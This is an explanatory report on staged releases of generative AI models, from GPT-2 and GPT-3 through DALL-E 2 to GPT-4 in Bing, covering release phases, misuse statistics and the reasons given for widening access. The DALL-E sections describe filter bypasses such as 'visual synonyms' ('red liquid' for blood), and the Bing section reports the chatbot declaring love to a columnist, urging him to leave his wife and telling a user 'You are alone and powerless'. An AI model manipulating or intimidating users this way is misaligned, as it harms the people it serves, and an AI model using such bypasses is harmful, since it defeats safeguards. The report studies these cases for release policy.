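# Phased public rollouts of generative AI models: what each phase revealed and what opened the next

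## What a phased rollout is, and how GPT-2 and GPT-3 began the practice

A phased rollout, also called a staged release, makes an AI model available in steps, each of which gives access to more people or to more of the model's capabilities. This report covers generative models, which produce text, images, speech or video in response to a request. The practice dates from 2019, when OpenAI released a text generator called GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Developers have often released models this way since, and in June 2026 the US government imposed phases of its own for the first time. Developers usually work in steps because they can't foresee everything people will do with a new model, so they want to learn from a small group before opening it to a larger one. Whether rollouts work this way depends on what each phase revealed and what led the developer to open the next.

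A phase is a period in which a defined group can use a defined set of a model's capabilities. When only invited or approved users have access, the phase is called a preview, or, in older usage, a private beta. General availability begins when anyone in the countries served can sign up or pay. Before then, a developer can limit the number of users, usually with a waitlist, or admit only certain kinds of user, such as academic researchers or companies whose plans it has approved. It can also hold back a capability or cap the volume of use with quotas. Some phases also limit access by country. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to general sign-up in 2021, developers in Cuba, Iran and Russia still had no access, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021).

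A developer can also release the model itself in stages, publishing a small version before a large one. In that case it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine its output. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) lists weights, datasets and code as the three main artifacts of a model, each of which a developer can open to a different degree. A model has open weights if anyone can download its files and run them, and the developer cannot recall it.

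Some further terms come up in every rollout. In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can find faults before release. A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use, such as a filter, a refusal, a usage cap or an account ban. Many safeguards rely on a classifier, a separate model that labels requests or outputs so that the system can block or reroute the harmful ones. A false positive occurs when a classifier blocks a harmless request. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or arranging requests to get past the safeguards. Developers now publish their tests, the risks they found and their safeguards in a document called a system card. Trusted access is a standing programme that gives vetted users capabilities that are closed to the public. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests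 models.

### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, but it could continue almost any opening with coherent paragraphs. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size. OpenAI withheld it, along with the training data and training code, and published a version about 8% as large.

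OpenAI was concerned that people could use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abuse on social media, and produce spam and phishing messages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company called its decision to withhold the model "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that withholding it would initially reduce the number of organisations able to do so and give the field time for discussion.

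In the February announcement, OpenAI committed only to discussing its strategy again in six months, not to releasing the larger versions. It first used the term "staged release" in a May update to the post. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described the stages as a revision of the original stance. OpenAI's report by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), instead describes one process that began in February. OpenAI therefore seems to have adopted the phased approach partway through this first rollout.

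| 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, updated report |

Between steps, four outside institutions studied the models, including the unreleased one. A partner could use the model only for approved research, had to report progress every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and Solaiman and colleagues suggested that a better system might vet participants once and then give them several models on the same terms. Trusted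 access later worked in roughly this way.

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's text. They first showed readers hand-picked continuations of a real *New York Times* story, using the best of the model's attempts. About 66% of readers found the 355-million version's articles credible. The figure was around 75% for the two larger versions, statistically close to that for the genuine article. A second study used continuations that had not been hand-picked and asked readers to score their credibility out of ten. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

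In its November announcement, OpenAI cited the small gap between the last two scores as a reason to go ahead. That is a weak argument, because small increases from one model to the next can add up to a large one. In August, OpenAI had drawn the opposite conclusion from Cornell's earlier results, writing that findings of this kind made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", though it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post.

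The most worrying result came from the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, where researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector missed most of their output, but it almost never mislabelled human writing as machine-generated, so even one or two flagged texts in a hundred from the same network would be grounds for suspicion.

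Detectors were still not as accurate as a website would need. In August OpenAI estimated that a website would need at least 99.9% accuracy, but its best classifier in November reached only about 95% on the full model's text. If the errors fell evenly on human and machine writing, the classifier would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human posts on a forum. OpenAI acknowledged that 95% accuracy was too low for a detector used alone. It also tested the model for bias and found, for example, that it tended to portray criminals as male. OpenAI published the bias findings in a "model card", a forerunner of the system card.

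To look for actual misuse, OpenAI monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and organised hate. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and a few explicit plans, but no code and no attacks. Those involved seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May, which suggested to Solaiman and colleagues that press coverage had prompted it. They acknowledged that this monitoring could catch amateurs but was unlikely to catch a state or a competent criminal group, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with language models, including GPT-2.

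OpenAI released the full model on 5 November. It cited the Cornell scores, the lack of strong evidence of misuse, the useful applications people had built (such as code completion and grammar correction), and a wish to give the field a test case of a completed staged release.

### The case against withholding

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported within a day of the February decision that academic specialists were largely negative about it. They said the model was nothing special and the only reason to withhold it was to generate publicity. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, so the stories about an AI too dangerous to release all appeared together. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* mocked the headlines but acknowledged that the embargo was ordinary practice.

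Hugh Zhang made a more careful objection in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know they exist, so the best defence is to make them as public as possible. Withholding a model also stops other researchers from checking results or building on them. Zhang thought that if OpenAI did want a delay, it should commit to a release date. The magazine also published an opposing article, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

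Much of this depended on how hard the model was to copy, and two attempts give good evidence. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model of the same size on at least as much hardware and meant to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His model turned out to be far weaker. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) gives error scores between two and thirteen times GPT-2's on three standard tests of word prediction. In August, Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had not worked on language models before, did much better. *OpenGPT-2* (2019), which they wrote with colleagues, reports scores similar to the original's on most datasets and puts the cost of computing at about $50,000. They also released the weights. Copying GPT-2 took some skill, but others had done it about six months after the model was announced.

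Cohen also argued that withholding the model slowed countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best available detectors of their own output. OpenAI's results partly contradict this. Its best detector used RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and beat detectors of equal capacity built from GPT-2. Defenders needed samples of GPT-2's output, which OpenAI had published in May. But samples from the standard model do not help much against a fine-tuned version, and researchers need the weights to study fine-tuning.

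More broadly, OpenAI defended the staged release as a precedent. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that since none existed, OpenAI was producing one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the stages had done little for a model so easy to replicate, but that later projects might see them as an option. Clark has since grown warier of the reasoning behind the release. Willison (2024) quotes a retrospective in which Clark warns against using imagined future risks to justify present policy. The episode is still in dispute. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, who co-wrote the GPT-2 report, accused the company of "rewriting history" about the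 launch after it published a 2025 account of how its thinking on safety had changed.

### GPT-3: from withheld weights to a hosted service

In June 2020, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an application programming interface (API) instead of publishing the weights in stages as it had with GPT-2. A customer's software sends text to OpenAI's computers and receives text back, but the customer never has a copy of the model. OpenAI can therefore see what customers ask for, limit how much they use, and cut them off, none of which it could do with GPT-2 once the files were out.

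OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for switching to an API. First, selling access would pay for research. Second, the models were too large for most organisations to run themselves. Third, nobody could predict how people would use the models, so it seemed safer to start small and "broaden access over time" than to publish a model it could not withdraw. All three reasons favour an API, so it is hard to tell from the choice alone how much safety mattered.

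The private preview of the GPT-3 API began with companies such as Reddit and Quizlet and with researchers at Middlebury. Before a customer's application could go live, OpenAI reviewed who would use it, how open-ended it was and how the customer planned to handle misuse. OpenAI considered an application especially risky if it let anyone generate unlimited text from any prompt. Though still called private, the preview grew large. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* cites company figures from March 2021 of more than 300 applications and tens of thousands of developers.

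The findings from this phase are the best early evidence that a phased rollout can teach a developer something. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation, which it had feared since GPT-2. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these purposes and had not expected others to be so common. Its examples are spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

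OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's output because past influence operations had relied on long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot in which a small number of customers could generate long texts, and found that the cap had little effect on violations of its policies. It came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger. OpenAI could not have learned this by monitoring forums in 2019. However, it gave no total to compare with the "hundreds" it reported, and a company can count only the misuse it detects.

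OpenAI ended the waitlist on 18 November 2021, saying that "our progress with safeguards" had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021). It cited models that followed instructions better, a free content filter for developers, review of applications and monitoring for misuse. Some limits remained, including a ban on adult content, which OpenAI kept because its system could not yet tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

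### Where the two releases sit on Solaiman's scale

Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report, had moved to the AI company Hugging Face when she published the scale that researchers can use to compare such cases. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access, from least to most open:

1. fully closed
2. gradual or staged release
3. hosted access, through a website or chat window
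4. access through an API
5. downloadable weights
6. fully open, with training data and all other components

GPT-2 is at the second level and GPT-3 at the fourth. As a system becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study it more easily, but the developer finds it harder to control the risks. Solaiman treats gating, the choice between giving access to selected users or to everyone, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or downloads. GPT-3 therefore stayed at the fourth level when its waitlist ended, because the form of access did not change.

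The second level fits awkwardly with the rest because it describes a schedule, while the others describe kinds of access. Each size of GPT-2 was downloadable from the day it came out, and Solaiman notes that the model might now count as downloadable. The GPT-3 preview was also gradual in the ordinary sense. For later rollouts, it is more useful to ask both what form the access took and who had it at each date. The form of access greatly affects whether a developer can keep to its schedule. For example, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its hosted release in 2022.

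### What opened the next phase

An expansion trigger is whatever led to the next phase. The stated trigger is the reason the developer gave. Other events, such as a rival's launch, often happen in the same weeks. They may have mattered more than the stated reason or not at all, and the dates alone are not enough to tell.

GPT-2 shows how hard it can be to separate what prompted a release from what merely coincided with it. OpenAI gave others' ability to train a similar model as one reason for releasing the 355-million-parameter version in May 2019. In November, it mentioned that larger language models had come out since August, but said it had "continued with our original staged release plan". By then, the Brown students' full-size copy had been public for more than two months. That copy probably influenced the November release, particularly since Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy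 was no longer a valid strategy when motivated actors could replicate the results. But OpenAI did not give it as a reason, so it counts as a coinciding circumstance for that release.

A release condition announced beforehand is more useful than a reason given afterwards, because the condition can go unmet. OpenAI came close to announcing one in August, when it said it planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. It never said how serious a finding would have to be to stop the release. Middlebury's models for generating extremist text came out that autumn, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

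OpenAI said it ended GPT-3's waitlist because of progress with safeguards, which in March 2022 it described as greater confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. Here too, it published no measurement of either the progress or the ability. OpenAI also had a possible commercial motive, since the API was meant to earn money from its first day and a waitlist limits sales, but this doesn't prove that revenue influenced the decision.

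Court records sometimes include reasons for release decisions that company announcements leave out. In October 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board proposing to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", partly to make it harder for new competitors to raise money. The email became public almost four years later through the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, and Willison (2026) reproduced it. It concerns a plan for an open model and is not evidence of why the waitlist had ended the year before, but it does show that competition influenced the timing of a release OpenAI was considering.

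## DALL-E 2 in 2022: from invited testers to open sign-up

In April 2022 OpenAI began a preview of DALL-E 2, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures and can edit or vary pictures that users supply. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers, as it had with GPT-3, but people could use DALL-E 2 through a web page without writing software. OpenAI went from the first invitations to open sign-up in about six months, compared with 17 months for GPT-3, and published some figures on misuse during that period.

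| Start (2022) | Who gained access | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| April | Up to 400 invited people, half of them OpenAI staff | Non-commercial use only; testers asked not to share photorealistic faces |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist | Better text filters and detection of violations |
| 20 July | Up to 1 million people from the waitlist, over several weeks | Paid credits, commercial rights, a technique to diversify images of people |
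| 28 September | Anyone in the countries served | Uploads of faces had returned the week before |
| November | Developers, through an API | Companies could build DALL-E 2 into their own products |

The dates follow OpenAI's posts as first published. The timeline now at the end of OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) puts several steps a month too early, but an archived copy of the post (OpenAI, 2022) has the right months.

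### The April preview

In February, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red-team the model. One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), and OpenAI did so. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* cites an OpenAI document that breaks down the 400 places in that release. Employees received 200, and 165 went to "company friends", a group that included board members, a few Microsoft employees, and friends and family of staff. Ten went to creative professionals, which leaves about 25 for researchers.

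People with a tie to OpenAI or its staff therefore held more than 90% of the 400 places. OpenAI said it kept the number small so that people could review the images and study potential misuse. That is a good reason to limit the number, but it doesn't explain why so many places went to people with ties to the company, who are unlikely to behave like the public. OpenAI acknowledged that this arrangement was not inclusive and could favour certain groups, but judged limited access to be the right starting point overall.

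Testers could not ask for violent, pornographic or political images, or for recognisable people by name. Each image carried a watermark, but Smithsonian Magazine noted that users could crop it out. OpenAI also banned commercial use, a change from GPT-3, which it had offered to companies while scholars were still testing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a researcher on OpenAI's policy team, had told Vox the year before that this overlap should "maybe" change for future models.

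OpenAI knew about DALL-E 2's biases before it gave anyone access. Its document on the model's risks included sample images of lawyers and flight attendants that showed gender and racial stereotypes, and stated that the model's outputs "sometimes reinforce societal stereotypes" (quoted in BigDATAwire, 2022). One of OpenAI's safeguards had made the problem worse. The company had removed violent and sexual images from the training data, partly because sexual content could disproportionately harm women. But many of the removed images showed women, so the filtered model generated fewer women overall. For the next version, DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and relied on narrower ones for the worst material.

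The red team's best-documented discovery was a way around the word filters. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls it a visual synonym: the user describes something harmless that looks like the forbidden thing. Visual synonyms got past the defences against sexually explicit images, which OpenAI strengthened before the preview began. In July, Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?* (2022) reported that users who could not ask for blood could still get much the same picture by typing "red liquid". More than a year later, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gave the same example for an early version of the new model. OpenAI concluded that any classifier that checks only the prompt is vulnerable to visual synonyms, and it built another classifier to check the finished images. The weakness that testers had found before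 the first phase therefore persisted through every later one, although OpenAI had fixed the particular cases they reported.

### What the May figures measured

On 18 May OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist. In *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, Jang (2022) reported that users had created more than 3 million images. OpenAI's system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations of the content policy, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible.

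Multiplying the two gives the rate of confirmed violations:

0.05% × 30% = 0.015%

That is fewer than 15 in every 100,000 images downloaded or shared. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* applied the rate to all 3 million images and concluded that 450 had broken the rules. But OpenAI's percentage covered only downloaded or shared images, and the company did not publish how many there were. The figure of 450 is therefore an upper limit on the violations OpenAI confirmed among those images. The total could approach it only if users had downloaded or shared nearly everything they made and the flagged share had been close to 0.05%. If they had downloaded or shared one image in ten, the same rate would give at most 45.

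The confirmed violation rate is not an upper limit on violations, and even less on harm, because it leaves out violations the system did not flag. Reviewers looked only at flagged images and confirmed 30% of them as violations, so about 70% were false positives. If the system caught half of all violations, the true rate would be double the confirmed one, and if it caught a tenth, ten times as high.

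OpenAI's later work on DALL-E 3 shows how much an automatic check can miss. While building a classifier for sexual content in the model's output, OpenAI tested successive versions on 64 unacceptable images, many with only a small offensive area. The first version caught one and the final version caught 50. On images from an early trial with users, the first version caught 73.5% and the final version caught 93.9%. The May figures came from a different classifier, so we can't use these results to correct those figures. The results show that the share a system catches can depend heavily on the kind of image, and OpenAI published no such share for DALL-E 2.

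The count also left out images that a user viewed or photographed on screen without downloading, and harms that broke no rule. For example, a page of images showing lawyers only as white men probably would not have led OpenAI to deactivate an account, though it listed such stereotypes among the model's risks. Most of the people who made these images were employees and friends who knew that OpenAI was reviewing their work.

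OpenAI used a better method for DALL-E 3. It analysed more than 100,000 requests from the early trial and found public figures in about 3,500 images, or just under 2.6%. Some appeared even though users hadn't named them, so a filter on names could not have kept them out. The 2.6% covers only public figures, so it is not comparable with the 0.015%, but it is based on what users requested and received, not only on what was flagged. Checking a random sample of DALL-E 2's 3 million images by hand would have provided the missing estimate.

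### Faces: a request, then a filter

Jang also reported that OpenAI had asked its early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces, and to report problematic images, while it worked on the model's biases. DALL-E 2 could still produce such faces, so the sharing restriction relied on testers to comply. OpenAI wrote that it believed the request had been effective in limiting harm, and extended it to people who joined in May.

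Later in the preview, OpenAI emailed testers that they could now share realistic faces of people who don't exist. Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* attributes the change to two new safeguards against deceptive images. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* reports that one of them blocked attempts to depict public figures. OpenAI's July list of safeguards included both this block and a filter that rejected any uploaded photo containing a realistic face.

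OpenAI had replaced a request about sharing faces with limits on what the system would accept. This was sensible for a service about to grow, since a request that works among 400 acquaintances may not work among strangers, but it meant that users could no longer edit photographs of themselves. OpenAI's reasoning had also shifted. In May it connected the face rule with bias, but the safeguards that allowed it to drop the rule dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), and the bias was still there when testers began sharing faces.

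### The diversity technique and the "12x" result

In July, shortly before it opened the model to many more people, OpenAI announced a technique to address the bias. It took effect when a request described a person without giving a race or gender, as in "firefighter". OpenAI said that early users had helped it design and evaluate the change by flagging biased images. In an internal evaluation, users were "12x more likely" to say that DALL-E's images included people of diverse backgrounds once the technique was on.

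The evaluation measured how often people said that images looked diverse before and after the change. It did not measure how closely the images matched any real population, and a twelvefold rise does not mean twelve times as much diversity. OpenAI published neither the starting rate nor the number of people it asked. If the figure compares shares of answers, the share before the change can't have been more than one in twelve, or about 8%, because twelve times anything larger would exceed 100%. The original images must therefore have looked very uniform. How diverse they looked afterwards is less certain, because a rise from 1% to 12% and one from 8% to 96% would both count as twelvefold.

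OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked, but users soon found out. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and received a picture of a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar request produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". Evidently the system was adding words to the end of the request before passing it to the model. In New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the system added a race and gender to underspecified requests, "with weights based on the world's population".

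Adding words to users' requests did not change the model itself, and its stereotypes were as strong as before. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the technique "a sticking plaster". Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected more to OpenAI's secrecy, which made it hard for the public to judge the model's quality or biases. OpenAI declined to give New Scientist access to run its own tests. Both criticisms are fair, but OpenAI could add the words in weeks without retraining the model, and going by users' judgements, the change made a visible difference.

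It is unclear how long that difference lasted or how far it extended. Luccioni, Akiki, Mitchell and Jernite later found that DALL-E 2 produced white men 97% of the time for prompts like "CEO" or "director", according to href.leiden.digital's *See how biased AI image models are*, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had used "CEO" as one of its examples of the technique, so the technique either failed on that example or was not active when the researchers collected their images. OpenAI kept the general approach for DALL-E 3, in which ChatGPT rewrites the user's request to describe people more diversely. It acknowledged that rewriting can change what the user meant, and that early versions had sometimes added people to scenes that had none.

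### A million invitations

On 20 July OpenAI announced that it would invite 1 million people from the waitlist over the coming weeks. Inviting that many at the pace it had set in May would have taken almost 20 years. Users could now sell the images they made, including those from the preview. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), users got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 each month after, and could buy 115 more for $15. Each credit covered one request, which usually returned four images, so an image made with bought credits cost a little over three cents.

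OpenAI gave safety improvements as its reason for opening sign-up. It wrote that they had helped it "gain confidence in the ability to invite more users", and it listed more accurate content filters, the limits on faces, the diversity technique, and better automated and human monitoring. Joanne Jang, DALL-E's product manager, told Michigan Public that there were still "a lot of unknown unknowns". The company did not update the May figures, so outsiders lacked the evidence most relevant to the decision, which was whether violations had become more or less common since the first people came off the waitlist.

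Computing demands had also held the rollout back. Generating images took so much computing that company officials feared the servers would fail if too many people used them at once, and testers could generate at most 50 images a day. Charging for use addressed this because heavy users now paid and everyone else had a small monthly allowance. In the July entry of its own timeline, OpenAI wrote that DALL-E became available "with pricing, which enabled onboarding over 1 million users". This suggests that safety improvements may have been necessary for the July expansion but were not sufficient.

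Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, expected the larger group to find ways round the rules, and warned that the result "could be disinformation on steroids". OpenAI could not have learned from the preview whether he was right, because the preview had tested a free research tool with vetted users, and the company was now opening a paid product to a million people it had not chosen individually.

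### Face uploads return and the waitlist ends

In September OpenAI lifted the ban on uploading photographs of faces, while access was still by invitation. It told users that filmmakers, for example, wanted to edit scenes with people in them, and that better safeguards now made this possible. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had made its filters against sexual, political and violent images more robust, reduced false flags, and developed new ways to detect and stop misuse. OpenAI still prohibited uploading someone's picture without their consent. Creative Bloq doubted that it could enforce this rule, and noted that many people had already got round the earlier ban, for example by editing a face in sections.

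In the spring, OpenAI had replaced a rule that relied on users' good behaviour with a filter, and now it removed the filter and relied partly on a rule again. It said it had minimised the potential for harm from deepfakes, but gave no measurement. But because OpenAI hosted the model, it could have blocked the uploads again the same day if the decision had turned out badly.

OpenAI ended the waitlist on 28 September. By then more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, so two days' output exceeded all the images users had made up to 18 May. In April OpenAI had kept the group of users small so that people could review the images they made. At this volume, human reviewers could see only a small fraction, and OpenAI depended on automatic detection to choose which images they saw. OpenAI again gave progress on safety as its reason for expanding access, saying that learning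 from real-world use had allowed it to improve its systems, "making wider availability possible today".

OpenAI was already testing an API with several customers, and it opened the API more widely in November, seven months after the preview began. This moved DALL-E 2 from hosted access to API access on Solaiman's scale.

### Stable Diffusion's leak, and whether rivals hastened the opening

Stability AI, a smaller company, had meanwhile planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, first letting people use the model on the company's computers and then publishing the weights. The weights leaked twelve days after hosted access began, and the official open release followed in August.

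Stability already planned to publish the weights, but the leak eliminated the interval between the two stages, when the company could have studied how people were using the model and improved its safeguards. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. Solaiman also says such leaks are hard to prevent because researchers share files within their circles and the developer can't monitor whether someone with access passes them on. Anyone who has the weights can remove the content filters.

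After Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022, people whose requests DALL-E 2's filters blocked could run a comparable model with no filters. Each of OpenAI's restrictions therefore prevented less harm than before but still drove users away. In September, OpenAI brought back face uploads and ended the waitlist. Creative Bloq thought that less cautious rivals such as Stable Diffusion had probably influenced the first decision, and VentureBeat mentioned Stable Diffusion's release when reporting the second.

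The order of events rules out part of this explanation. OpenAI announced by far the largest expansion, the million invitations, in July, before Stable Diffusion's open release. When OpenAI dropped the waitlist ten weeks later, DALL-E 2 had more than 1.5 million active users. Opening sign-up followed naturally from the July plan, and OpenAI might well have done it that autumn without a competitor.

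Competition was already a concern at OpenAI during the April preview, when Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers were keen to release DALL-E 2 "because they were seeing that others were catching up". The preview also gave others a reason to compete. OpenAI had warned in its risk document that merely demonstrating the technology could lead others to invest in it. Demand from people who could not get in also encouraged a free imitation, DALL-E mini, whose makers later renamed it Craiyon to avoid confusion with OpenAI's model. In October, the month after the waitlist ended, Altman named Stability in his email to the board as a competitor to get ahead of.

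Competition probably hastened DALL-E 2's opening somewhat. The evidence is strongest for face uploads, which OpenAI banned as a stated safeguard in July but allowed two months later, after a competitor with fewer restrictions had appeared. The end of the waitlist can be explained without competition. A firmer conclusion would require internal records from August and September 2022, or the violation rates that OpenAI stopped publishing after May. If those rates fell before the September decisions, that would support OpenAI's claim that better safeguards had made wider access possible.

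## GPT-4 in 2023: text through Bing first, image input months later

OpenAI's next large model, GPT-4, accepts text and images and answers in text. The public got text input more than seven months before image input. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, added a text version to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023 and opened it to everyone by May. OpenAI demonstrated image input in March but withheld it from most customers until late September, although it had finished training the model in 2022.

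### Bing Chat's first week

When someone asked the new Bing a question, it searched the web and passed the results to GPT-4, which wrote an answer with links to its sources. People could ask follow-up questions in a chat window. Microsoft opened a preview by waitlist on 7 February. The company started with a few thousand users and planned to admit millions by the end of the month, according to SupplyChainBrain. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing* (2023) that limiting access would let it learn how people used and misused the service before a broader release.

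The most conspicuous problem, the chatbot's unnerving replies, appeared within days. On 14 February Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, chatted with Bing for two hours. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the chatbot declared its love for Roose and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Roose admitted trying to push the system out of its comfort zone. The chatbot also repeatedly insulted the appearance of Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press and then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023).

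Microsoft reviewed the first week in a post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series and traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggested that a very long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the person writing to it. Both explanations fit the way the system worked. With each new question, Bing sent the model the recent conversation, the search results and Microsoft's standing instructions. After many turns, the model was therefore working partly from its own earlier replies, and a few strange replies probably made others more likely.

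In the same post, Microsoft reported that 71% of testers had given the answers a thumbs up. Most people were asking short questions, so the rating could be high even if a few long conversations went very badly.

### Why internal testing had missed it

Microsoft began red teaming GPT-4 with OpenAI in late summer 2022, at first without any safeguards, and then ran several rounds on Bing itself. It also automated part of the testing. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, and a program played the user. GPT-4 then labelled the conversations under guidelines that Microsoft had refined until the labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers. This method can produce many test conversations, but only of the kinds for which someone has thought to write a template.

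Much of the preparation concerned harmful content, and those safeguards partly worked. A filter removed the reply when Roose's conversation turned to engineering a deadly virus, but declarations of love did not set it off in the same way. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the company had not expected people to hold hours-long conversations that turned personal. Microsoft wrote in its 21 February post, *The new Bing and Edge*, that internal testing would not typically find such long sessions, and that finding them was "the very reason" for the preview. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that these things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

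That defence is only partly convincing, because Microsoft had already tested a chatbot called Sydney on the public in India, starting in late 2020 with earlier models. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta posted some of Sydney's replies on Microsoft's support forum. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) quotes several, including "You are alone and powerless", sent after Gupta warned that she might report the chatbot. *Fortune* could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble those Roose and O'Brien received.

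The Microsoft representative who replied on the forum asked whether the complaint was about Bing at all. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote in February that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases, as Semafor reported. An earlier phase had apparently revealed the problem three months before the launch, but the complaint never reached anyone who could act on it.

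OpenAI may also have seen the risk. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to wait for further training. Neowin noted that the *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, so the warning is less certain than the forum post.

The evidence is firmer that the two companies skipped a step in their own review. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Musk v. Altman that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk but wanted OpenAI to set a precedent for more powerful ones. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by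 the reporter Keach Hagey, adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's board about the test. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in India and later confirmed it, according to Madhyamam. It is unclear which model produced the replies Gupta posted.

### The caps on conversation length

On 17 February, three days after Roose's chat, Microsoft limited each session to five turns, each made up of one question and one reply. After the fifth, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier exchanges from the model's input. Microsoft then raised the limit in steps.

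| 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |

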